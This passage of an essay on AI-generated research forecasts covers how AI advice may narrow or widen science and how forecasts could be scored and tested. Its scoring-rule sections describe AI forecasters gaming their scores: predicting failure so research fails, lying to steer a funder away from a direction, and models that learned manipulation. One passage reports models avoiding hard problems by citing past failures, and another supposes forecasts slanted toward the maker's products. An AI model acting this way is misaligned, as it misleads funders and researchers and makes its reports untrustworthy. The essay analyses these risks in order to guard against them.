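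The incentives in the study resemble those in the ten-lab example. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of that gap surely reflects which scientists choose to use AI. But a young scientist looking at those numbers would have little reason to avoid AI for the sake of the field's variety.

Evidence about language models as a source of ideas is more relevant but more artificial. When Ajith and colleagues simulated a year of AI papers, the invented papers were less varied than real ones, as described earlier. The simulated author teams and the earlier works they drew on were more varied than in reality, so variety was probably lost when the model turned those works into ideas. GPT-5 wrote every paper, which makes this the extreme case of ten labs with one adviser. Real researchers would bring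 problems and results that the model had never seen.

The way developers choose a model could make its advice even more conventional. Wang and colleagues scored proposals by how well they matched later papers, and their tests included two existing systems built for open-ended invention. Using the largest model tested, these systems scored 55.3 and 60.8, while the same model scored 63.0 when simply asked for a proposal. Wang and colleagues rightly warn that these results don't show how good the two systems are in general. But a developer who kept only the highest-scoring system would discard the two built for open-ended invention.

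The best evidence on the other side comes from Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), a study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. After biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes in July 2021, basic research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins with known shapes. They found no sign so far that early drug development had followed.

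AlphaFold's predictions were public and identical for every reader, yet they spread researchers out. They described proteins without recommending which ones to study. They also added the most information where the least was known, which made neglected proteins easier to work on. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that AI draws scientists to topics with plenty of data, since AlphaFold supplied something close to data for topics that had none. A research forecast might widen a field in the same way if it gave people new information about ideas that few had tried. A list of the ten most promising topics would be more likely to narrow the field.

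The game of Go shows that AI can widen a field and then narrow it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, on its successor, AlphaGo Zero. By playing against itself, the program rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of new ones. Top players now study the program's openings, which have become standard. Players know more good openings than before, but they all learned the new ones from the same source.

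### A consensus that AI overturned

The events of October 2026 suggest that AI advice can do more than repeat what experts already believe. Much of theoretical computer science rested on a belief about 3-SAT, a puzzle with a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and holds if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to find whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With n switches, there are 2ⁿ settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every method needs time that grows as 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero. Under this hypothesis, better methods could make c smaller, but the time needed would still grow exponentially.

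OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the exponent in the new method grows more slowly than n. The exponent divided by n therefore shrinks towards zero as the puzzle gets larger, so no fixed c satisfies the hypothesis. Researchers had used ETH to derive limits on many other problems. Fortnow notes that those limits may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them.

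Researchers seem to have kept looking for faster methods despite the belief, and neither Fortnow nor Gasarch says it stopped them. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier, in which one of his reasons for believing ETH was that many people had tried and failed to find a fast enough method. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, people had also found real shortcuts for the puzzle, though none that escaped exponential growth.

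The belief may have discouraged work on other problems, because researchers could infer from it where a search would probably be wasted. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody was likely to disprove such assumptions soon, and that they therefore indicated that certain problems were extremely hard. One was finding a much faster way to count the edits needed to turn one string of text into another. A student who read that would have had a sensible reason to choose a different topic, though whether many did is a guess.

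Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, complains more broadly that complexity theorists became absorbed in puzzles of their own making and forgot the practical question of which methods are efficient. OpenAI's result gives him some support. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the method is no better than trying every setting of the variables unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. If Recht is right, researchers can narrow their field without AI, so a fair test of AI advice would compare it with researchers who follow the fashions of their field rather than with ten who choose independently.

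The refutation shows that a model trained on human writing can reach results that contradict the consensus in that writing, but the same model might not have recommended the attempt. A forecaster asked in 2024 whether anyone would soon refute ETH would have found Gasarch's good reasons for saying no. Models seem to have a similar habit when they do research. According to an article in Scientific American, many mathematicians find that models try to get out of hard problems by pointing to people's failed attempts. In the case it describes, the people running the model told it not to dismiss the problem as unsolved and to spend at least eight hours on it.

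Forecasts also matter less when a lab can easily attempt many problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in early October, and that its AI had solved under 10 percent of those it was given, so the company must have tried more than 3,700. A lab that can try every direction doesn't have to choose one, and it loses little if a forecast was wrong about one of them. This works in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, but it won't help much with a drug trial that takes five years.

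Even so, two of the leading labs reached the same result within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation of ETH that one of its models found. The overlap might reflect similar models that tend to select similar problems. But ETH was an obvious target for anyone who wanted to show what their AI could do, so two labs with quite different models might well have chosen it too.

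### When a shared forecast would help

A shared forecast is most useful where labs would gain from a common tool. OpenAI and Anthropic both translated their refutations into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Each theorem added to Lean's library makes later proofs easier to write, so contributors benefit from one another's work, as chipmakers benefited from standard wafer carriers. A forecast that AI would soon produce hundreds of proofs would have given universities a reason to invest in the same checker. Such a forecast helps only if it is specific enough to build for and labs gain more from a common tool than from a better one of their own.

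A forecast could also give people time to prepare. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts overnight in early October. When the company gave outside experts its first version of the ETH proof, Impagliazzo found it completely unreadable, 许 reports, and the team had to produce a clearer one before publication. With a year's warning, mathematicians could have recruited reviewers and agreed on what a readable proof should contain.

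The same argument applies to safety research, where delays do more harm. If a reliable test for a dangerous ability takes two years to develop, a forecast must give at least two years' warning for the test to be ready in time. Today's models are poor at predicting when advances will come, so a cautious funder would start earlier than the forecast requires. Publishing a forecast also would not get the test funded, because every lab would find it useful but none would profit from it. Similarly, no chip supplier would build the mask-inspection microscope until SEMATECH organised the money.

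### Races and interested forecasters

A published forecast could do harm by drawing rival labs into a race. Suppose an AI model predicts that a certain method will let AI systems improve themselves much faster. A lab that had been cautious about the method now has to assume that its competitors have read the same prediction. If the first lab to succeed would gain a large advantage, the labs are in a race, and each has reason to spend less time on tests. That incentive existed before the forecast, but the forecast may have led all the labs to pursue the same method a year earlier. The danger is much smaller when everyone gains, as with a vaccine method that its discoverer publishes, or when labs were already racing to develop the method.

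AI-generated forecasts may also favour the companies that build the models. The companies that supply the most capable models sell computing and compete in research. A model might recommend directions that need a lot of computing, or default to its maker's methods as the starting point. This could happen without anyone intending it, because those methods may appear often in the training material. Intel had to send delegates to conferences and invest in suppliers to get its preferred technology into the roadmap, whereas an AI company could influence thousands of labs through the ordinary answers of a product they already use.

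The bias would matter most for labs that rely on one model and treat it as impartial. A lab that asks two competing companies' models and gets different answers at least knows that it has a choice to make. If it can test both suggestions in an afternoon, neither company's bias is likely to do it much harm. Labs whose experiments take years are the most exposed, because they would have spent the money long before they could find out that the advice was bad.

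## How could AI research forecasts be published and tested so that they do not mislead?

Labs that cannot quickly test an AI model's advice have to rely on how the developer trained the model and how others tested it. Rewarding the model for accuracy may be bad for research, because a forecaster can sometimes score better by making outcomes easier to predict, as with the biased coin described earlier.

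### Why paying for accuracy can reward failure

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a research direction has a 60 percent chance of success if the forecaster announces 60 percent, because labs then invest in it. If the forecaster announces 5 percent, labs stay away and the chance is 5 percent. Both forecasts are fixed points, meaning that each matches the chance of success that results from announcing it, so the forecaster could honestly announce either.

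| Announced and true chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475 |

Announcing that research will fail cuts the penalty by about 80 percent. A 95 percent forecast of success would score just as well if the research succeeded as a 5 percent forecast would if it failed, so the score rewards certainty about either outcome. But making research fail is usually easier than guaranteeing that it succeeds.

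A scoring rule, such as the Brier score, is proper if honest forecasts get the best expected score when forecasts cannot affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any rule that strictly rewards honesty under that condition, there are situations in which forecasts do affect the outcome and the only correct forecast does not get the best score.

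In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react. If the AI published a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent, the probability of a run would match it. By the paper's formula, though, the AI would get its best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. The run would then happen about 95 percent of the time, for an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a correct forecast of 10 percent.

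Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast's error was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. With only two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But the rewards for accuracy become absurdly uneven, with millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this, so changing the rule will not fix a forecast of which of ten research directions will win.

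This does not mean that today's models try to steer research. Most tests so far have used finished research, which forecasts cannot change. The risk grows when people choose forecasters by their public record. If two models have the same information but one makes gloomier forecasts, that one will look more accurate on topics like the one in the table, and labs may switch to it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the ways a model could come to influence outcomes even if its developers never trained it to.

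### Scoring only the answers nobody saw

Stuart Armstrong's solution is to score a forecaster only on answers that nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an AI that only answers questions. After each answer, a random draw determines whether to hide it, and the chance of hiding it is usually small. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and then scores the answer. Users see all the other answers, but these don't count towards the score.

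The AI therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. If the research direction in the table would succeed 40 percent of the time without an announcement, its best answer is 40 percent, and the AI gains nothing by discouraging labs.

But the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The correct public forecast was 10.5, because publishing it would make the profit 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

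The method also needs many questions. If the draw hides one answer in 20, the AI must be asked 20,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Somebody must also do the research when the answer is hidden, or there will be no result to score. And users must not put the same question to a second AI, since its answer could influence the outcome. This last condition is probably impossible to meet for research forecasts, because thousands of labs can ask several similar models.

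*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) suggests a variant that hides answers only inside the AI's own planning model. Users still get every answer, but a forecast's accuracy depends on how well the AI can predict what would happen without that forecast, which is hard to check.

Armstrong and O'Rourke have a more practical idea for choosing between research projects. A funder pays for the project the AI recommends and another picked at random from the same list, then rewards the AI according to how much better its choice did. The recommendation could still help the recommended project by attracting good researchers, so the funder should not tell the teams or the judges which project the AI chose.

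### Forecasts for different levels of investment

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each thing people might do. For example, it might give a 40 percent chance of success if five labs invest and a 10 percent chance if only one does. If the two cases are equally likely, a single forecast would be 25 percent, which is little help to someone deciding how many labs to fund.

Suppose a forecast gives a 10 percent chance of success if one lab is funded and a 40 percent chance if five are, and each lab costs $5 million. If success is worth $100 million, the expected net gain is $15 million from funding five labs and $5 million from funding one. If success is worth only $50 million, five labs lose $5 million on average and one breaks even. The two probabilities also indicate how the labs affect each other. Five labs that each had an independent 10 percent chance would have a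 41 percent chance of at least one success, so a forecast of 40 percent implies that they hardly help or duplicate one another. A forecast of 80 percent would suggest that they need each other's work.

For a similar reason, Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to state how AI timelines depend on investment. They argue that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does not help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance.

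Conditional forecasts can also remove the feedback. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds 50 percent, and distancing always works. Any forecast that gives a single probability is then wrong, but the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

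This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition. But a research forecast might also attract better scientists or persuade labs to keep trying for longer, which the number of labs would not capture. The forecaster would then have to add the scientists' ability and the labs' persistence to the conditions.

When forecasts influence funding, forecasters can also improve their expected scores by lying. Boeken and colleagues give an example that fits research funding well. Suppose direction A would succeed 50 percent of the time and direction B 25 percent, and a funder picks the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster sends the funder to A and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that A has only a 20 percent chance, but forecasts B honestly, sends the funder to B and lowers the expected penalty to about 0.19. The lie goes undetected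 because nobody tries A.

Hudson's remedy is to use two forecasters and reward each only for outscoring the other. The funder acts on the more optimistic forecast for each direction. If one forecaster gives direction A a 20 percent chance and the other honestly gives it 50 percent, the funder chooses A, and the first has an expected penalty of 0.34 against the second's 0.25. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the funder to an easier question, because that helps both forecasters equally. In small experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulative behavior that models had already learned. However, the main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and two models trained on the same papers could easily share an error.

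Another solution, from Boeken and colleagues, is to subtract the part of the penalty that comes from unavoidable chance. The penalties of 0.24 and 0.0475 in the first table come entirely from chance, so both would average zero and the forecaster would have no reason to prefer failure. To estimate that part, the scorer needs at least two outcomes under each condition. This is feasible for a training method that many labs can test, but not for a telescope that only one country will build.

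Learning the probabilities takes more data. Researchers would need a record of comparable directions, some pursued by one lab and some by five, including failed attempts that labs may never have published. Even then, simply comparing their success rates would mislead, because labs crowd into directions that already look promising. A funder could avoid this by taking proposals it considers about equally good and drawing lots to decide which get one lab and which get five. By a standard calculation, it would need 32 directions in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10 and 40 percent. That comes to 192 lab projects, which is realistic for quick machine-learning experiments but not for drug trials.

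The number of possible conditions also grows quickly. Ten directions with three levels of investment each make 59,049 combinations. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that prediction markets, where people bet on events, cannot cover so many questions, and that AI could. They also note that models often give inconsistent probabilities, which readers can check for. For example, if either one lab or five labs will work on a direction, with equal probability, a model that forecasts a 10 percent chance with one lab and 40 percent with five should put the overall chance at 25 percent.

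### A test with sealed forecasts

A randomised experiment could measure how much published forecasts change research. A forecasting group would have an AI model write several hundred specific predictions, each with a deadline, and store them in a dated archive that nobody can alter. The group would randomly choose which predictions to publish and which to keep sealed until their deadlines. Judges who do not know which predictions were public would decide whether each came true.

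If 70 percent of the published predictions and 50 percent of the sealed ones come true, publication accounts for 20 percentage points. The 50 percent is a better measure of the model's skill because nobody could act on the sealed predictions.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a related test that assigns predictions at random, regardless of what the forecaster believes. This test compares the effects of opposite predictions directly, but someone would have to publish many predictions they thought were false. The sealed test avoids that problem, but it only compares publishing a prediction with withholding it.

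There is a precedent in chemistry. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, had doctoral students write 43 new encyclopedia articles. They grouped the articles by author, branch of chemistry and type of topic to keep the two halves similar, then randomly chose half to publish on Wikipedia and held back the rest. After comparing both sets with the wording of later journal papers, they estimated that publication changed about one in 300 meaningful words in related papers, mostly in less influential journals. A later version of the study lowered the estimate to about one in 830, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*.

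A second set of articles, on econometrics, got less than a thirtieth as many views, too few for a useful test. A forecasting group should therefore publish its predictions where researchers will see them, and should count the readers.

The test would also need enough predictions in each group. Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the number at which the expected difference would be just statistically significant, but a test with that many predictions would miss a real effect about half the time. The last column instead uses a standard calculation for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

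| Published predictions that come true | Sealed predictions that come true | Bare minimum per group | Number per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 46 | 93 |
| 60% | 50% | 190 | 388 |
| 55% | 50% | 766 | 1,565 |

Even with 100 predictions in each group, a measured gap of 20 percentage points could reflect a true effect from about 7 to 33 points.

Leaks make the effect of publication look smaller. If one in five sealed predictions leaks and has the same influence as a published one, 54 percent of the sealed predictions come true and the gap shrinks to 16 points. A lab could also ask the same model directly and get much the same prediction, in which case the experiment would measure only what publication adds to private advice. Measuring the full effect would require a model that nobody else can use, and few companies would keep their best model off the market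 for a year.

Spillover between topics is harder to deal with. Suppose 60 percent of the predictions in each group would have come true if none had been published. Publishing half of them draws researchers away from the sealed topics, so the success rate rises to 70 percent in the published group and falls to 50 percent in the sealed group. The groups now differ by 20 points, but the overall rate is still 60 percent because publication only moved successes from one topic to another.

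The group could detect this by publishing different shares of its predictions in different fields. If sealed predictions do worse in fields where it published most of its predictions, publication is probably drawing researchers away from the sealed topics. This test needs many fields, because topics in the same field tend to rise and fall together. With ten predictions per field and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of predictions needed in each comparison group rises from 93 to about 177, or 18 fields.

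The effect of the published predictions could also depend on how the group spreads them among readers. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges who saw a prediction in some of their cases. Giving all of those cases to one judge, instead of splitting them between two, changed the measured effect by up to a factor of ten for some groups of people and hardly at all for others. This simulated result suggests that one lab reading 50 predictions may react quite differently from 50 labs reading one each.

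If published predictions come true less often than sealed ones, that may be good news. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention early-warning systems for students at risk of dropping out, which should prevent some of the dropouts they predict. A warning about a dangerous AI method should likewise help people prevent harm, so nobody should seal one for the sake of an experiment.

A group that is unwilling to seal any forecasts could use the randomness in a model's answers. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) explains that random variation in predictions makes it possible to identify their effect on outcomes. A language model might give 40 percent on one run and 50 percent on the next, so the group could publish one of the two at random. Because such differences are small, the group would need a very large number of predictions to detect an effect.

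### What to borrow from the chip roadmaps

The roadmaps also suggest some easier precautions, starting with regular revision. Spencer and Seidel contrast the roadmap with American surveys of physics, which appeared in 1966, 1972 and 1986 with no further update planned. An AI forecast could go out of date within months. But revision also makes it easy to hide mistakes. The expected date for EUV, for example, kept moving a few years ahead. A publisher should therefore keep every edition available and score the first forecast as well as the last.

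The ITRS used red boxes to mark problems that nobody knew how to solve. Such marks are less useful in research, where almost every important problem would be red, and they could discourage attempts like the one that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They would help more if they separated problems that many people have tried and failed to solve from those that hardly anyone has tried. An AI model can compile a record of these attempts from published work, though it will miss failures that labs didn't publish.

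Keeping several options open, as the roadmaps' organisers did, protects against a bad forecast, but it can leave too few labs working together on any one option. If solving a problem takes six labs, ten labs split evenly between two options can't solve it. Several options make sense for ideas that one lab can test alone, but labs eventually have to pick one when they need a shared tool or standard.

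In 1992, each of the roadmap's working groups had a named chair, so readers knew whom to question. Sarma and colleagues similarly named the three language models that drafted most of their study. An AI forecast should also come with the exact version of the model, the instructions it received, and the names of the forecast's editors and funders. But readers cannot tell from a name how far to discount a forecast. Everyone in the chip industry could see that Intel favoured EUV, yet Intel still had great influence.

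Disclosure is more useful if it includes how much the forecaster stands to gain. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a forecaster that wants both a good accuracy score and approval for a project. Suppose a funder wants to approve projects with at least a 50 percent chance of success, and the forecaster values approval as much as a 0.04 improvement in its Brier score. Exaggerating the chance by 20 percentage points worsens the expected score by 0.2², or 0.04, which cancels the gain from approval. A funder who requires a forecast of at least 70 percent will therefore approve the right projects, because a forecaster whose project has less than a 50 percent chance would lose more by exaggerating that far than it would gain from approval.

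The method can score a forecast only if the project produces a result, which rejected projects rarely do. It also fails if approval is worth more than 0.25 to the forecaster, because the required forecast would exceed 100 percent. For a company that expects to sell billions of dollars of computing to whoever follows its advice, approval is probably worth much more than that, and a funder would do better to get the forecast from someone else.
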